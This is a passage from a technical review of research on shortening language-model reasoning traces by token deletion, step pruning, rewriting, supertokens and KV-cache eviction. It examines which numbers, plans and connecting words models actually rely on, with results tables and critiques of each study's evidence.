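| TokenSkip | 50% | 47.8% | 9,824 | 3.3% |

The gains at 87% are not convincing. Ten points on AIME is only three problems. Yuan and colleagues also limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, while R1's traces for similar problems averaged about 5,800, so shortening a trace also changed how much of it could fit into training. The losses at 50% to 60% are much too large to explain this way.

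These results look even worse next to the original model's score. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ConMax*, measured 79.6% on MATH-500 for the same Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct without extra training, at only 580 tokens per problem. The two groups' test settings may differ, but it seems that training on heavily thinned traces can be worse than not training on traces.

TokenSkip also made the trained models' traces longer as it deleted more. Yuan and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models tended to get stuck on hard problems and repeat themselves up to the limit of 32,768 tokens. One model working on a problem about roots of unity derived the same equation over and over. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TokenSkip deletes the words that normally end a trace, so the model never learns to stop.

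The claim that most responses reached the 32,768-token limit even with 90% of the tokens kept is overstated. At that setting, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 6,997 tokens on MATH-500, which would be impossible if most responses had reached the limit. The model trained on full traces averaged slightly more, at 7,244 tokens. Heavier deletion seems to cause the looping.

A model that works out a correct result and then fails to stop is marked wrong, just like a model that was missing a number it needed. The fall in accuracy to 47.8% therefore reflects both lost information and lost habits, such as stopping after reaching an answer, and nobody has separated the two effects.

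ConMax had much better results by having a model rewrite the traces. Hu and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model a question and a full trace, and trained it by reinforcement learning to write a shorter one. A second, unchanged model supplied the reward:

$$R=S_{\text{ans}}+\beta\, S_{\text{think}}$$

$S_{\text{ans}}$ is the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens given the shortened trace. $S_{\text{think}}$ is the average log-probability of the shortened trace itself, and including it discourages strings of disconnected keywords. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the shortened traces, wrote 4,906 tokens per problem instead of 8,603, and its average accuracy on five tests was 53.5% instead of 54.2%. The 14B version wrote 29% less and lost 1.5 points of accuracy.

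Both parts of the reward mattered. Without $S_{\text{think}}$, the 7B model lost 2.8 points. Rewarding the joint probability of trace and answer led to a loss of 3.0 points and traces 5% longer than before, because the answer makes up so little of the text that it hardly affected the reward. Prompting the compressor to shorten traces, without reinforcement learning, lowered the 7B model's score by 16 points.

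ConMax shows that long traces can be shortened considerably with little loss in performance if the shorter text resembles what a reasoning model might naturally write. It is weaker evidence about which individual words can be removed, because the compressor can rephrase as well as delete.

### Deleting whole steps

Deleting complete steps avoids gaps in the middle of a sentence. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, treated each paragraph of a trace as a step and chose steps for deletion by their entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was while writing them. If $p(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ coming next, the entropy at that position is

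$$H=-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

The entropy at each token position is zero when the model gives one token all the probability and one bit when it splits the probability equally between two. The entropy of a step is the sum of the entropies at its token positions.

Li and colleagues prove a bound that motivates deleting steps with low entropy. For a step $S_j$ and the final answer $A$,

$$I(S_j;A\mid \text{all other steps})\le H(S_j\mid \text{earlier steps})$$

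The left side is the information that the step adds about the answer beyond what the other steps give. If the earlier steps almost determine the step, it can't add much information about the answer.

The bound is correct, but it measures information and ignores computation. In the sum (42 + 84) × 4 − 5, a model that has written "126 × 4 =" is almost certain of 504, so the entropy there is close to zero. Deleting 504 removes no information, because 126 and 4 determine it, but the model has to redo the multiplication in a later step. Low entropy suggests that a step is recoverable, but whether the model needs it depends on how easily it can redo the work. The bound also grows when it covers several steps, since their entropies add up, so it doesn't guarantee that deleting most of a trace is safe.

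To test the idea, Li and colleagues took finished traces and replaced the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy with a marker for skipped text. They then gave the shortened traces back to the same model, without retraining it, and had it write only the final answer. In a trial on 50 problems, they varied how many steps they removed. When they removed the lowest-entropy steps first, accuracy held up until more than 80% were gone. When they removed steps at random, it began to fall at 40%. When they removed the highest-entropy steps first, it fell immediately, and beyond 40% it was lower than with no trace at all. The sample is small, with a standard deviation of about 6 points, but the three curves are far enough apart to make their order believable.

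The pruned 80% of steps contained only 27% to 33% of the tokens on MATH-500 and 36% to 55% on AIME, so most of them must have been short. This is partly because the method adds up entropy over each step, which gives short steps low totals. Li and colleagues also define an average per token to correct for length, but their description of the pruning uses the sum.

For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with traces of more than 20,000 tokens on AIME, they report a useful comparison with no trace at all:

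| Trace given to QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 92.4% | 79.1% | 66.7% |
| 80% of steps removed | 91.8% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| 90% of steps removed | 91.0% | 70.4% | 66.7% |
| None | 88.5% | 62.1% | 56.7% |

On MATH-500 the whole trace adds less than 4 points, so even a very destructive deletion could hardly lower the score. AIME 2024 is a better test because the trace adds 17 points there, and the shortened version keeps 12 of them. On AIME 2025 the shortened trace keeps nearly all of the benefit, but the AIME tests are so small that one or two problems can account for the difference.

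Smaller reasoning models gave similar results. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces each lost about 7 points on AIME 2024 and at most 2 on MATH-500. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 79.3% to 81.5%, but those percentages correspond to 23 correct out of 29 and 22 out of 27. The two scores therefore seem to leave out different problems, and the model may have answered one fewer problem correctly.

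As with greedy pruning, the model may just be copying an answer already written in the finished trace. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model halfway through a problem could have continued without the deleted steps.

Li and colleagues also tried removing individual low-entropy tokens, again without retraining. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped sharply when they removed 20% of the tokens this way, though it had not when they removed whole steps containing 40% of the tokens. They attribute the drop to broken sentences. Another likely cause is that numbers and names copied from earlier text also have low entropy, so this rule deletes some of the values a calculation depends on.

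Finally, Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write traces with skip markers itself. On AIME 2024, its traces shrank from 15,843 tokens to 6,839, and its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.1%. In the same comparison, TokenSkip lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on AIME for 28% fewer tokens, and by 5.2 points on MATH-500 for 11% fewer. TokenSkip did poorly here, but it did not produce the runaway length that Yuan and colleagues saw. The starting models may explain the difference, because Li and colleagues used models that could already finish a long trace, while Yuan and colleagues' model had to learn this from damaged examples.

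### Merging phrases instead of deleting them

A trace can also use fewer tokens without losing any text. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) gave models new tokens for phrases the models often write, such as "Let's check". They found the phrases with byte-pair encoding, the standard procedure for building a vocabulary, which repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into one. The procedure normally joins tokens only within words, but Zhao and colleagues let it join words too, and kept the 250 most frequent results for each model as "supertokens".

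Such phrases are good candidates because most of their tokens are easy to predict once the phrase has begun. In QwQ-32B's traces, the later tokens of a merged phrase had an average entropy of 1.03 bits, compared with 1.27 for tokens outside such phrases. The gap is modest but grows with phrase length. In phrases of 16 or more tokens, the entropy was 79% lower.

After fine-tuning with supertokens added to their vocabulary, three reasoning models wrote traces that were 8.1% shorter on average. The same fine-tuning without supertokens left the length almost unchanged, so the supertokens account for the reduction. Across five maths tests, QwQ-32B's traces went from 10,046 to 9,379 tokens, and its accuracy went from 63.4% to 64.2%.

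Zhao and colleagues checked unusually carefully whether accuracy stayed the same, by testing whether any change was demonstrably within 2 points in either direction. Of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, three met this standard, 11 gave results too noisy to decide, and one, a 70-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, showed a real loss of 3.3 points.

Replacing a four-token phrase with a supertoken leaves one set of keys and values in the cache for the model to reread, instead of four. The lightly retrained models still worked with fewer places to read from and fewer steps of computation per phrase. Other researchers have separately tested whether a model needs the phrase itself, by suppressing words such as "wait".

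Supertokens did not always shorten the traces. When Zhao and colleagues trained QwQ-32B with a method that adjusts fewer weights, it used supertokens about as often, but its traces on AIME 2024 averaged 14,109 tokens, compared with 14,082 for the original model. The model must have written more text in about the same number of tokens.

### Comparing the methods

In the table below, "share kept" refers to the shortened traces a model was trained on. If the model wasn't retrained, it refers to the trace the model read or was allowed to write. "New length" is the length of the traces a retrained model then wrote by itself.

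| Method | Unit removed | Model and test | Full trace, tokens | Share kept | New length | Accuracy | Retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSkip | Tokens | Qwen2.5-14B, GSM8K | 313 | 60% | 181 | 93.1% → 92.7% | Yes |
| TokenSkip | Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 213 | 50% | 113 | 86.2% → 78.2% | Yes |
| TokenSkip | Tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 503 | 50% | 292 | 48.6% → 40.2% | Yes |
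| Truncation | End of output | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 213 | 49% | – | 86.2% → 7.0% | No |
| TokenSkip | Tokens | Qwen2.5-14B with R1 traces, MATH-500 | 5,012 | 50% | 9,824 | 90.2% → 47.8% | Yes |
| Conditional selection | Tokens | Qwen2.5-14B with R1 traces, MATH-500 | 5,012 | 58% | 2,036 | 90.2% → 75.6% | Yes |
| ConMax | Any text, by rewriting | Qwen2.5-7B, five tests | 8,603 | Not fixed | 4,906 | 54.2% → 53.5% | Yes |
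| Step entropy | Paragraphs | R1-trained Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 3,704 | 70% | – | 88.2% → 88.2% | No |
| Step entropy | Paragraphs | R1-trained Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 15,843 | 64% | – | 63.3% → 56.7% | No |
| Step entropy | Paragraphs | R1-trained Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 15,843 | 20% of steps | 6,839 | 63.3% → 57.1% | Yes |
| Supertokens | None | QwQ-32B, five tests | 10,046 | All text | 9,379 | 63.4% → 64.2% | Yes |

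Trace length alone doesn't explain how much compression hurts performance. ConMax shortens long traces by 43% with little loss, while TokenSkip lowers an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 8 points on very short ones. The methods that do well on long traces keep whole steps or fluent sentences, and the worst results come from deleting scattered tokens. Difficulty also seems to matter, since the step-entropy method does more harm on AIME than on the easier MATH-500.

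### Why retraining changes the question

As with Deng and colleagues' multiplication models, a retrained model's success doesn't show that the original model ignored the deleted words.

The shortened trace about Marcus and Leo leaves out the equals sign. In "26-5=21", the original model predicts 21 from the position of the equals sign, so it has one more token in which to do the subtraction after reading the 5. In "26 - 5 21", the model has to produce 21 directly after the 5. If fine-tuning teaches it to subtract one token sooner, which it can, the equals sign becomes unnecessary, even though the original model may well have done the subtraction there.

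The way researchers make the training data adds to the problem. They start from complete traces, which the original model wrote with all its earlier words still available, and Xia and colleagues keep only the traces that reached a correct answer. By then, the words that helped the model reach that answer have already had their effect. Conditional selection goes further by giving its scoring model the correct answer, which the model writing the trace didn't have.

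Failure after retraining is just as hard to interpret. The model that repeats an equation until it runs out of space may have lost the ability to stop at the right point, which would be weak evidence about whether the original model ever reread the deleted words.

Experiments without retraining address the question more directly, and they suggest that retraining makes a large difference. Li and colleagues' unretrained 14-billion-parameter model lost accuracy when about 20% of its tokens were removed, while Xia and colleagues' retrained 14-billion-parameter model still performed well with 42% fewer. The experiments also differ in their scoring rules, problems and trace lengths, so the gap can't be attributed to retraining alone. Isolating its effect would require making the same deletions in the same traces, with and without retraining.

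## Do numbers and conclusions matter more than connecting words?

TokenSkip kept every number in the shortened trace about Marcus and Leo and mostly cut grammatical words. Its importance scores imitate how GPT-4 edits meeting transcripts, so these choices may have little to do with what a reasoning model uses. Singh and Hakkani-Tür's greedy pruning is a better test because its scores come from a language model's own predictions. It also favours numbers and symbols, at least in short traces.

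### How greedy pruning ranks tokens

Greedy pruning repeatedly deletes the token whose removal leaves the most probable text. A language model, the pruner, supplies the probabilities and rescores the remaining tokens after each deletion. The order of deletion ranks the tokens from most to least dispensable.

For a question $Q$, a remaining trace $R_K$ and an answer $A$, the answer-only and joint objectives are

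$$L_{\text{answer}}=\log P(A\mid Q,R_K),\qquad L_{\text{joint}}=\log P(R_K,A\mid Q)$$

Most of the experiments use the joint objective. Under it, deleting token $r_i$ changes the total by

$$\Delta_i=-\log P(r_i\mid Q,r_{<i})+\sum_{t>i}\left[\log P(y_t\mid \text{text without } r_i)-\log P(y_t\mid \text{text with } r_i)\right]$$

where $y_t$ runs over the rest of the trace and the answer. The term before the sum is what the total gains because it no longer has to account for $r_i$, and it is large if $r_i$ was a surprising word at that point. The sum is the effect on everything that follows, which is usually a loss. The best candidates for deletion are therefore words that the model would not have predicted and that later words don't depend on.

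Suppose a girl has 42 red beads and 84 blue ones, and the question asks for half of the total. The trace is "Now she has 42 + 84 = 126, so half is 63." The table gives invented log-likelihoods for five of the possible deletions, where higher is better. The full text scores −8.7. Bold marks the deletion chosen in each round.

| Token deleted | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | **−6.9** | – | – |
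| so | −8.4 | **−6.6** | – |
| she | −9.5 | −7.5 | **−7.2** |
| has | −10.6 | −8.8 | −8.5 |
| 126 | −14.1 | −12.3 | −12.0 |

Pruning removes "Now" first because the model was unlikely to predict it and nothing later depends on it. It keeps 126 because without it, a comma would follow an equals sign and 63 would be harder to predict.

After three rounds the trace is "has 42 + 84 = 126, half is 63." In round 3, deleting "has" would have lowered the total from −6.6 to −8.5, but now that "she" is gone, "has" is an odd way to begin, and deleting it would raise the total.

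### Which kinds of words go first?

Singh and Hakkani-Tür used gpt-5-mini to sort the tokens of 1,000 GSM8K traces into six categories, and tracked how many tokens in each category survived. When they ran the model twice on the same traces, it gave the same label to more than 90% of tokens on average. They also checked 20 traces by hand and found no systematic errors.

In the table, "chance" means the rate under random deletion. If half the trace remains, a category at chance has lost half its tokens.

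| Category | Examples | Survival under the joint objective |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic maths | digits, operators, equations, currency signs | Far above chance |
| Names and objects | Natalia, wallet, pages | Near chance |
| Narration | first, so, let's, we need to | Near chance |
| Grammar | the, of, and, punctuation | Near chance |
| Arithmetic in words | half, twice, total, remaining | Below chance |
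| References | she, it, they, this | Far below chance until late |

Numbers and symbols clearly survive pruning best. Connecting words are split between two categories, narration and grammar, and both shrink at about the same rate as the whole trace. Pruning removes pronouns first, probably because the remaining text usually makes clear who or what they refer to.

The analysis can't show whether conclusions matter more than other steps, because conclusions have no category of their own. An equation that gives the final result counts as symbolic maths, like every other equation, and the phrase "the final answer is" counts as narration.

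Part of the advantage of symbols may come from the joint objective, which improves little when an easily predicted token is deleted. Symbols tend to be easy to predict, which is why surprisal pruning, a comparison method that deletes the most predictable tokens first, removes many of them early.

The answer-only objective doesn't have this bias, and the pattern is weaker there. The pruner still keeps symbols more often than chance and removes pronouns early, but both are closer to chance, and arithmetic in words, narration and names are almost exactly at chance. The pruner may also be copying the answer from the trace, which would make most other tokens about equally dispensable.

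The choice of pruner also affects which words are kept. Llama-2-7B, which solves 25% of GSM8K problems compared with 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, still tended to keep symbols and remove pronouns. Unlike Qwen2.5-7B, it kept names more often than chance, and it removed grammatical words earlier.

### Can other models learn from the remaining tokens?

Singh and Hakkani-Tür compared pruning methods with random deletion, which the TokenSkip paper did not do. Two stronger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the reasoning traces. Each method cut the same traces to the same length, and weaker student models were then trained on the results.

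Students trained on greedily pruned traces were the most accurate at every length on GSM8K, and also did best on the harder MATH and MMLU-Pro tests. Students trained on TokenSkip's traces were less accurate, and random deletion and surprisal pruning did much worse when they removed a lot of text. H2O, an eviction method that ranks tokens by the total attention they receive, also did worse than greedy pruning when Singh and Hakkani-Tür used its ranking to delete text. Training on pruned traces also shortened the students' own writing, from 189 tokens per problem after training on full traces to 134 after training on 70% of the tokens.

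Greedy pruning evidently keeps words that make good training examples. The joint objective also keeps the text probable, and therefore fairly natural, which may help a student regardless of what the original model needed. ConMax did better for the same reason when its reward included the probability of the shortened trace. Consistent with this, students were less accurate when greedy pruning used the answer-only objective, and using the weaker pruner lowered their accuracy even more.

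The ranking also changes as the trace shrinks. Singh and Hakkani-Tür tried to predict which tokens greedy pruning would delete over the next 10% of the trace. A ranking computed just before those deletions predicted them better than one computed on the full trace, and the gap grew as pruning continued. This fits the idea that redundancy determines which tokens are needed, since deleting one copy of a number makes the remaining copy more important.

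Attention predicted the scores well. For each token, Singh and Hakkani-Tür recorded the average attention it received from later tokens in every head of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a small neural network on 200 traces to predict the likelihood after each deletion. On 1,000 new traces, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.88.

Heavily read tokens aren't necessarily the important ones. The network could give each head its own weight, positive or negative, and some heads may mainly reveal that a token is a digit or a pronoun. H2O's ranking, which adds up attention across heads, produced weaker students. Attention seems to contain a lot of information about which tokens are safe to delete, but adding it up across heads hides much of that information.

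All of this evidence comes from traces of up to about 500 tokens that ended in a correct answer, generated by ordinary instruction-tuned models. Singh and Hakkani-Tür tested no large reasoning models. Long traces contain abandoned attempts and repeated checks, so the balance between categories could be quite different in them.

The amount of computation required is a big obstacle to finding out. Pruning 8,000 GSM8K traces of about 250 tokens each to 70% of their length took around 20 hours on eight H100 processors. In the worst case, computation grows with the fourth power of the length, so a trace of 10,000 tokens, which is 40 times as long, could take about 2.5 million times as much.

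### What does EpiKV keep from long traces?

In *EPIKV*, Kolawole and Smith (2026) work with traces thousands of tokens long from two models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Their eviction method is called EpiKV.

Many eviction methods rank tokens by their attention weights. FlashAttention, the fast attention software that most servers use, saves memory by never storing the full table of weights, so those methods need slower or specially written software. EpiKV uses hidden states instead, the vectors that represent a token inside the model. For each new token $t$, it measures how far the hidden state at layer $l$ has moved since the previous token:

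$$g_l(t)=\lVert h_l(t)-h_l(t-1)\rVert_2$$

A large jump might mark a point where the model completes a step or commits to an idea, which Kolawole and Smith call an epiphany. The size of the jumps drifts over a long trace, so they subtract the average of the last 64 tokens and divide by the standard deviation. The result is $z_l(t)$. For the Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, the score is

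$$s(t)=z_{10}(t)-z_{21}(t)$$

A token scores 2.5 if its jump is two standard deviations above the recent average in layer 10 and half a standard deviation below it in layer 21.

To choose the layers, Kolawole and Smith took correctly answered traces, overwrote 32 tokens at a time with filler, and had the model write the answer again. They marked a token as important if overwriting a stretch that contained it changed the answer. On MATH-500, jumps in layer 10 correlated with importance at 0.11, and jumps in layer 21 at −0.21. Both correlations are weak, and with only about 72 independent traces, the standard error is 0.12, so the figure for layer 10 alone could easily be chance.

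In one labelled trace, the model counts the divisors of 196. Replacing a stretch of the trace with filler changed the answer for only three of the 62 stretches. One contained the plan for solving the problem and the other two contained the conclusion. Replacing the factorization of 196 did not change the answer, although the count depends on it. This agrees with the idea that conclusions matter more than working, but the model was answering from a nearly complete trace, so it could read the conclusion without the working. The filler was also partly responsible for the changed answers. It was the token that normally ends a text, and in a larger comparison that stop signal caused about a third of the changes.

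Besides these jumps, the full version of EpiKV uses a small sample of current attention. Every 128 tokens, it recomputes the queries of the last eight tokens at a single layer and compares them with the cached keys, so it doesn't need the full table of weights. EpiKV limits how many tokens each part of the trace can keep. Within each part, the full version ranks tokens by this recent attention, while the version without the query term ranks them by $s(t)$.

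The table gives accuracy on 495 MATH-500 problems. With a full cache, the Llama-based model scored 69.9% and the Qwen-based model scored 79.0%. RaaS, a method from Hu and colleagues, evicts tokens based on how long ago they last received attention.

| Model and method | Budget 512 | Budget 1,024 | Budget 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, EpiKV | 66.5% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama-8B, EpiKV without queries | 57.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% |
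| Llama-8B, RaaS | 64.8% | 69.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen-7B, EpiKV | 66.1% | 75.2% | 78.0% |
| Qwen-7B, EpiKV without queries | 63.0% | 70.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen-7B, RaaS | 65.3% | 69.9% | 73.1% |

EpiKV is clearly ahead of RaaS on the Qwen-based model at 1,024 and 2,048 entries, but the two are too close to separate on the Llama-based model. Ranking by hidden-state jumps alone lowers the Llama-based model's score by 9 points at the smallest budget, so what the model is currently reading seems to be a better guide to which tokens to keep than whether a token once marked a turning point.

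In one trace, the model calculates the perimeter of a hexagon from the perimeter of one of the six triangles that make it up. EpiKV keeps almost all of "3s = 21", the result "s = 7 inches" and the final "6 * 7 = 42 inches". It evicts much of the explanation around them, including a description of drawing lines from the centre and a restated definition.

The trace only partly supports keeping conclusions and dropping connecting prose, because EpiKV also keeps "Hmm", "step by step" and most of a phrase in which the model stops to check for a mistake. It keeps 834 of the 1,347 tokens it ranks, so it is bound to keep many ordinary words. Kolawole and Smith report that the version without queries evicts more of the connecting prose on the same problem, and that version is less accurate at small budgets. They don't count the kept tokens by category, so a comparison with greedy pruning's six categories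 isn't possible.

Lost numbers also don't explain most of the lost accuracy. At a budget of 1,024 on the Llama-based model, the version without queries finished with a wrong answer on 60 problems, the same as the full cache. The difference came from runs that reached the 8,192-token limit without answering, which rose from 89 to 122. In one of these, the model found the correct answer, 2220, and then restated it hundreds of times. With the query term, 91 runs reached the limit without answering, almost the same as with the full cache.

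The kind of word may be too crude a guide to whether a reasoning step matters. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict whether a step is removable. Classifiers that used the model's internal state at that step, which includes information from the earlier text, were right at least 80% of the time. Those that used only the step's own words did moderately well. This is to be expected, since the same equation can be essential in one trace and redundant in another.

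### What happens when a number changes?

Researchers can test whether a model needs a number by deleting it, and whether it reads the number by changing it. For example, when a model is working out (42 + 84) × 4 − 5, they could change the intermediate result from 126 to 136 and let the model continue. If it then writes 136 × 4 = 544, it has read the changed number. If it writes 504, it has probably gone back to the question or to its earlier working.

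In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. The model multiplied with near-perfect accuracy when it wrote out its steps. Without them, it began to struggle when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger ones.

Before changing any numbers, Zhu and colleagues removed the words from the multiplication traces and trained the model on what was left. The line "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" became "3*8 4 2". Accuracy stayed about the same and sometimes rose. Words are easy to delete here because "digit" and "carry" appear at the same points in every trace and so add no information. The product 24 could also be dropped without harm, since the digit 4 and the carry 2 already contain it.

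Zhu and colleagues then took traces that the trained model had written in full, replaced one intermediate number at random, cut off everything after it, and had the model continue from there. In one case, they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in a computation of 8493 × 7. The model then wrote 59471 instead of 59451, which is the result the wrong carry implies.

In 7,383 of 9,999 multiplication problems (74%), the model's final answer followed the changed number. The rate was higher on the grid puzzle. When the changed number was a carry, the correct product was still on the same line, so the model could have detected the conflict, but it usually used the wrong carry.

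About half of the 2,616 failures came from shortcuts. While multiplying 7967 by 1000, for example, the model worked through the digits one at a time, but then seems to have copied 7967 from the question instead of assembling the result from those digits. Changing a carry didn't affect the product because the model never used that carry. In another 767 failures, the model added up its partial results incorrectly, so those cases don't show whether it had read the changed number.

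This is strong evidence that later steps read intermediate results, at least in a small model trained on a rigid procedure, but it doesn't show that the model needs them. A model that continues from an incorrect 126 might recompute the correct number if that result were missing.

Larger reasoning models often recover even from wrong text. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine reasoning models partway through their own traces on 600 maths problems that every model could solve. They inserted a wrong step or an invented fact, had each model continue eight times, and counted a problem as a success if at least five continuations were correct. Most models came close to a perfect score. Early interruptions did more harm than late ones, and smaller models were less reliable.

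Recovering from some kinds of interruption more than tripled the length of the trace. The test may also have been easier than intended. The printed example of a wrong step is a correct restatement of the problem, and every trace still contained the earlier correct steps, so a model that noticed an error could go back to them.

*Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) reports a less encouraging result, although on a smaller model. When Qwen3-4B started from a partial solution with exactly one mistake, it reached the right answer only 20% of the time, and the mistake typically carried through to the end. Training on flawed beginnings raised accuracy to 24%, while training only on clean problems resulted in 19%.

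These results are compatible if models differ in how much they check their work. Zhu and colleagues' model learned from flawless traces that contained no checking, so its training didn't teach it to question a carry. A model that often checks its work can read a wrong number and still reject it. If such a model follows a changed number, that is good evidence that it read the number, but if it doesn't, that is poor evidence that it failed to read it.

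### Why can models learn from wrong numbers?

Training experiments seem to show that numbers hardly matter. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then made versions of the traces with a share of the digits replaced by random ones, and trained the same model on each version. They averaged scores across MATH-500, AIME 2024 and two other sets of competition problems.

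| Training traces | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 16.7% | 54.2% |
| Correct digits | 89.2% | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| 20% of digits random | 88.4% | 30.0% | 64.5% |
| 50% of digits random | 87.6% | 36.7% | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6% | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 5.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |

When 70% of the digits in the training traces are random, a three-digit number stays correct only about 5% of the time, so most of the arithmetic is wrong. Yet average accuracy falls by only 4.3 points.

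That drop looks bigger when compared with the gain from training. Correct traces raised the average by 12.1 points and badly corrupted ones raised it by 7.8, so corruption removed more than a third of the gain. On MATH-500, it removed almost all of the gain. The scores appear to come from single runs, which gives the average a standard deviation of nearly 3 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

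A language model learns how often each token follows a given text, which explains the collapse when every digit is random. If 70% of digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% are untouched and a tenth of the random ones happen to be right. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so a model that picks the most likely digit will still write the correct one. If every digit is random, all ten digits are equally likely, and the model learns to write random digits.

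So the model can average out the errors, and it already knew how to add. It mostly had to learn how to organize a long trace. Li, Cao and colleagues found that training on traces with correct digits but shuffled steps gave lower accuracy on all four tests than training on traces with mostly wrong digits and the steps in order. Average accuracy with the shuffled steps was 56.1%, only about 2 points above the untrained model.

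In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using naturally occurring mistakes. They sorted 48,000 traces by whether the final answer was correct and trained models on each group. Across several models and maths tests, models trained only on traces with wrong answers were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on traces with correct answers. However, a single slip can produce a wrong answer, so most of the numbers in those traces may have been correct.

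Yu, Liang and colleagues also tested models on the problems they had seen answered wrongly in training. Qwen3-4B-Base got 34.6% right, compared with about 13% before training and 36.4% after training on correct traces, so it had evidently not memorized the wrong answers.

Consistent mistakes do more harm than random digits, at least to a very small model. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) inserted realistic errors into GSM8K solutions. In most versions they carried the error through every later step, so the trace looked coherent. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on correct solutions scored 43.6%, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The score fell to 13.8% when every training example was corrupted.

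Further training with rewards for correct answers brought accuracy back to about 60%, whether the earlier examples had been right or wrong. With rewards alone, the model reached only 35%. When the earlier examples were just eight three-line traces, all containing false sums, the model still reached 69.3% after reward training. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a trace from the examples and the reasoning from the rewards.

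*Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that models trained from scratch on traces unrelated to their problems performed about as well as models trained on correct traces. The written steps in such a model may not work like steps of reasoning at all, which is a good reason not to assume that models always reread their traces for content.

These training results don't contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that later steps use earlier numbers. The wrong numbers are in the training examples, and the model writes new numbers when it solves a test problem. If it has learned to lay out a calculation and can already add, it will write 42 + 84 = 126 and then use that correct 126 in later steps. The accuracy score measures what the model learned from the examples, with the numbers in its own trace left intact.

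Removing a number while the model is solving a problem is a different test, because the number is part of that problem. Without 126, the model must find another copy, add 42 and 84 again, or go wrong. Even a well-trained model may need the number, and training it on bad examples doesn't show whether it does. To find out, researchers would have to take a model trained on random digits, let it solve a problem, and then delete or change the correct numbers it writes.

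## Do plans and words such as “wait” matter?

Greedy pruning favours numbers and symbols, but work on longer traces seems to conflict with this. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found that plans and expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, is that always the case?", influence the rest of a trace more than calculations do.

Bogdan and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. They picked ten MATH problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens. GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function. Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts 20%, plans 16%, and expressions of doubt, which include backtracking, 14%. They left out the end of each trace, where over 98% of the model's continuations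 reached the same answer.

### Forcing an answer and resampling the rest

A simple way to measure a sentence's importance is to interrupt the model and make it answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times after every sentence and compared the answers with those from one sentence earlier. They measured the difference with the KL divergence:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

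Here $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the shares of answer $a$ in the two sets. The divergence is zero if the shares match. With only two possible answers, the divergence is 0.83 if the right answer's share goes from 20% to 80%.

Calculations changed the forced answers most, as one would expect, since an interrupted model can only give an answer it has more or less worked out. But a plan written much earlier may have determined which calculation the model would do. Forced answering doesn't measure this effect, because the model is interrupted before it can carry out the plan.

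Resampling avoids the problem by letting the model finish. For each sentence $S$, the model continues 100 times from just after it, and 100 times from just before it, so that it writes some other sentence $T$ in that place. Bogdan and colleagues keep only the continuations in which $T$ differs in meaning from $S$, as judged by a small model that turns sentences into vectors. The importance of $S$ is then

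$$D\big(p(a\mid T\text{ in place of }S)\,\|\,p(a\mid S)\big)$$

where $a$ is the final answer. By this measure, plans and doubts matter more than calculations and recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also trained on R1's traces, showed the same pattern.

A calculation can score low even if the model needs it. A model that has written "126 × 4 =" will write 504 on almost every attempt, so resampling produces few alternatives to compare it with. Bogdan and colleagues found that resampled calculations often had the same meaning as the original, while resampled plans and doubts differed more often. They also warn that the estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten replacements differ. Resampling mainly detects sentences that settle something the earlier text left undecided, and calculations usually settle little.

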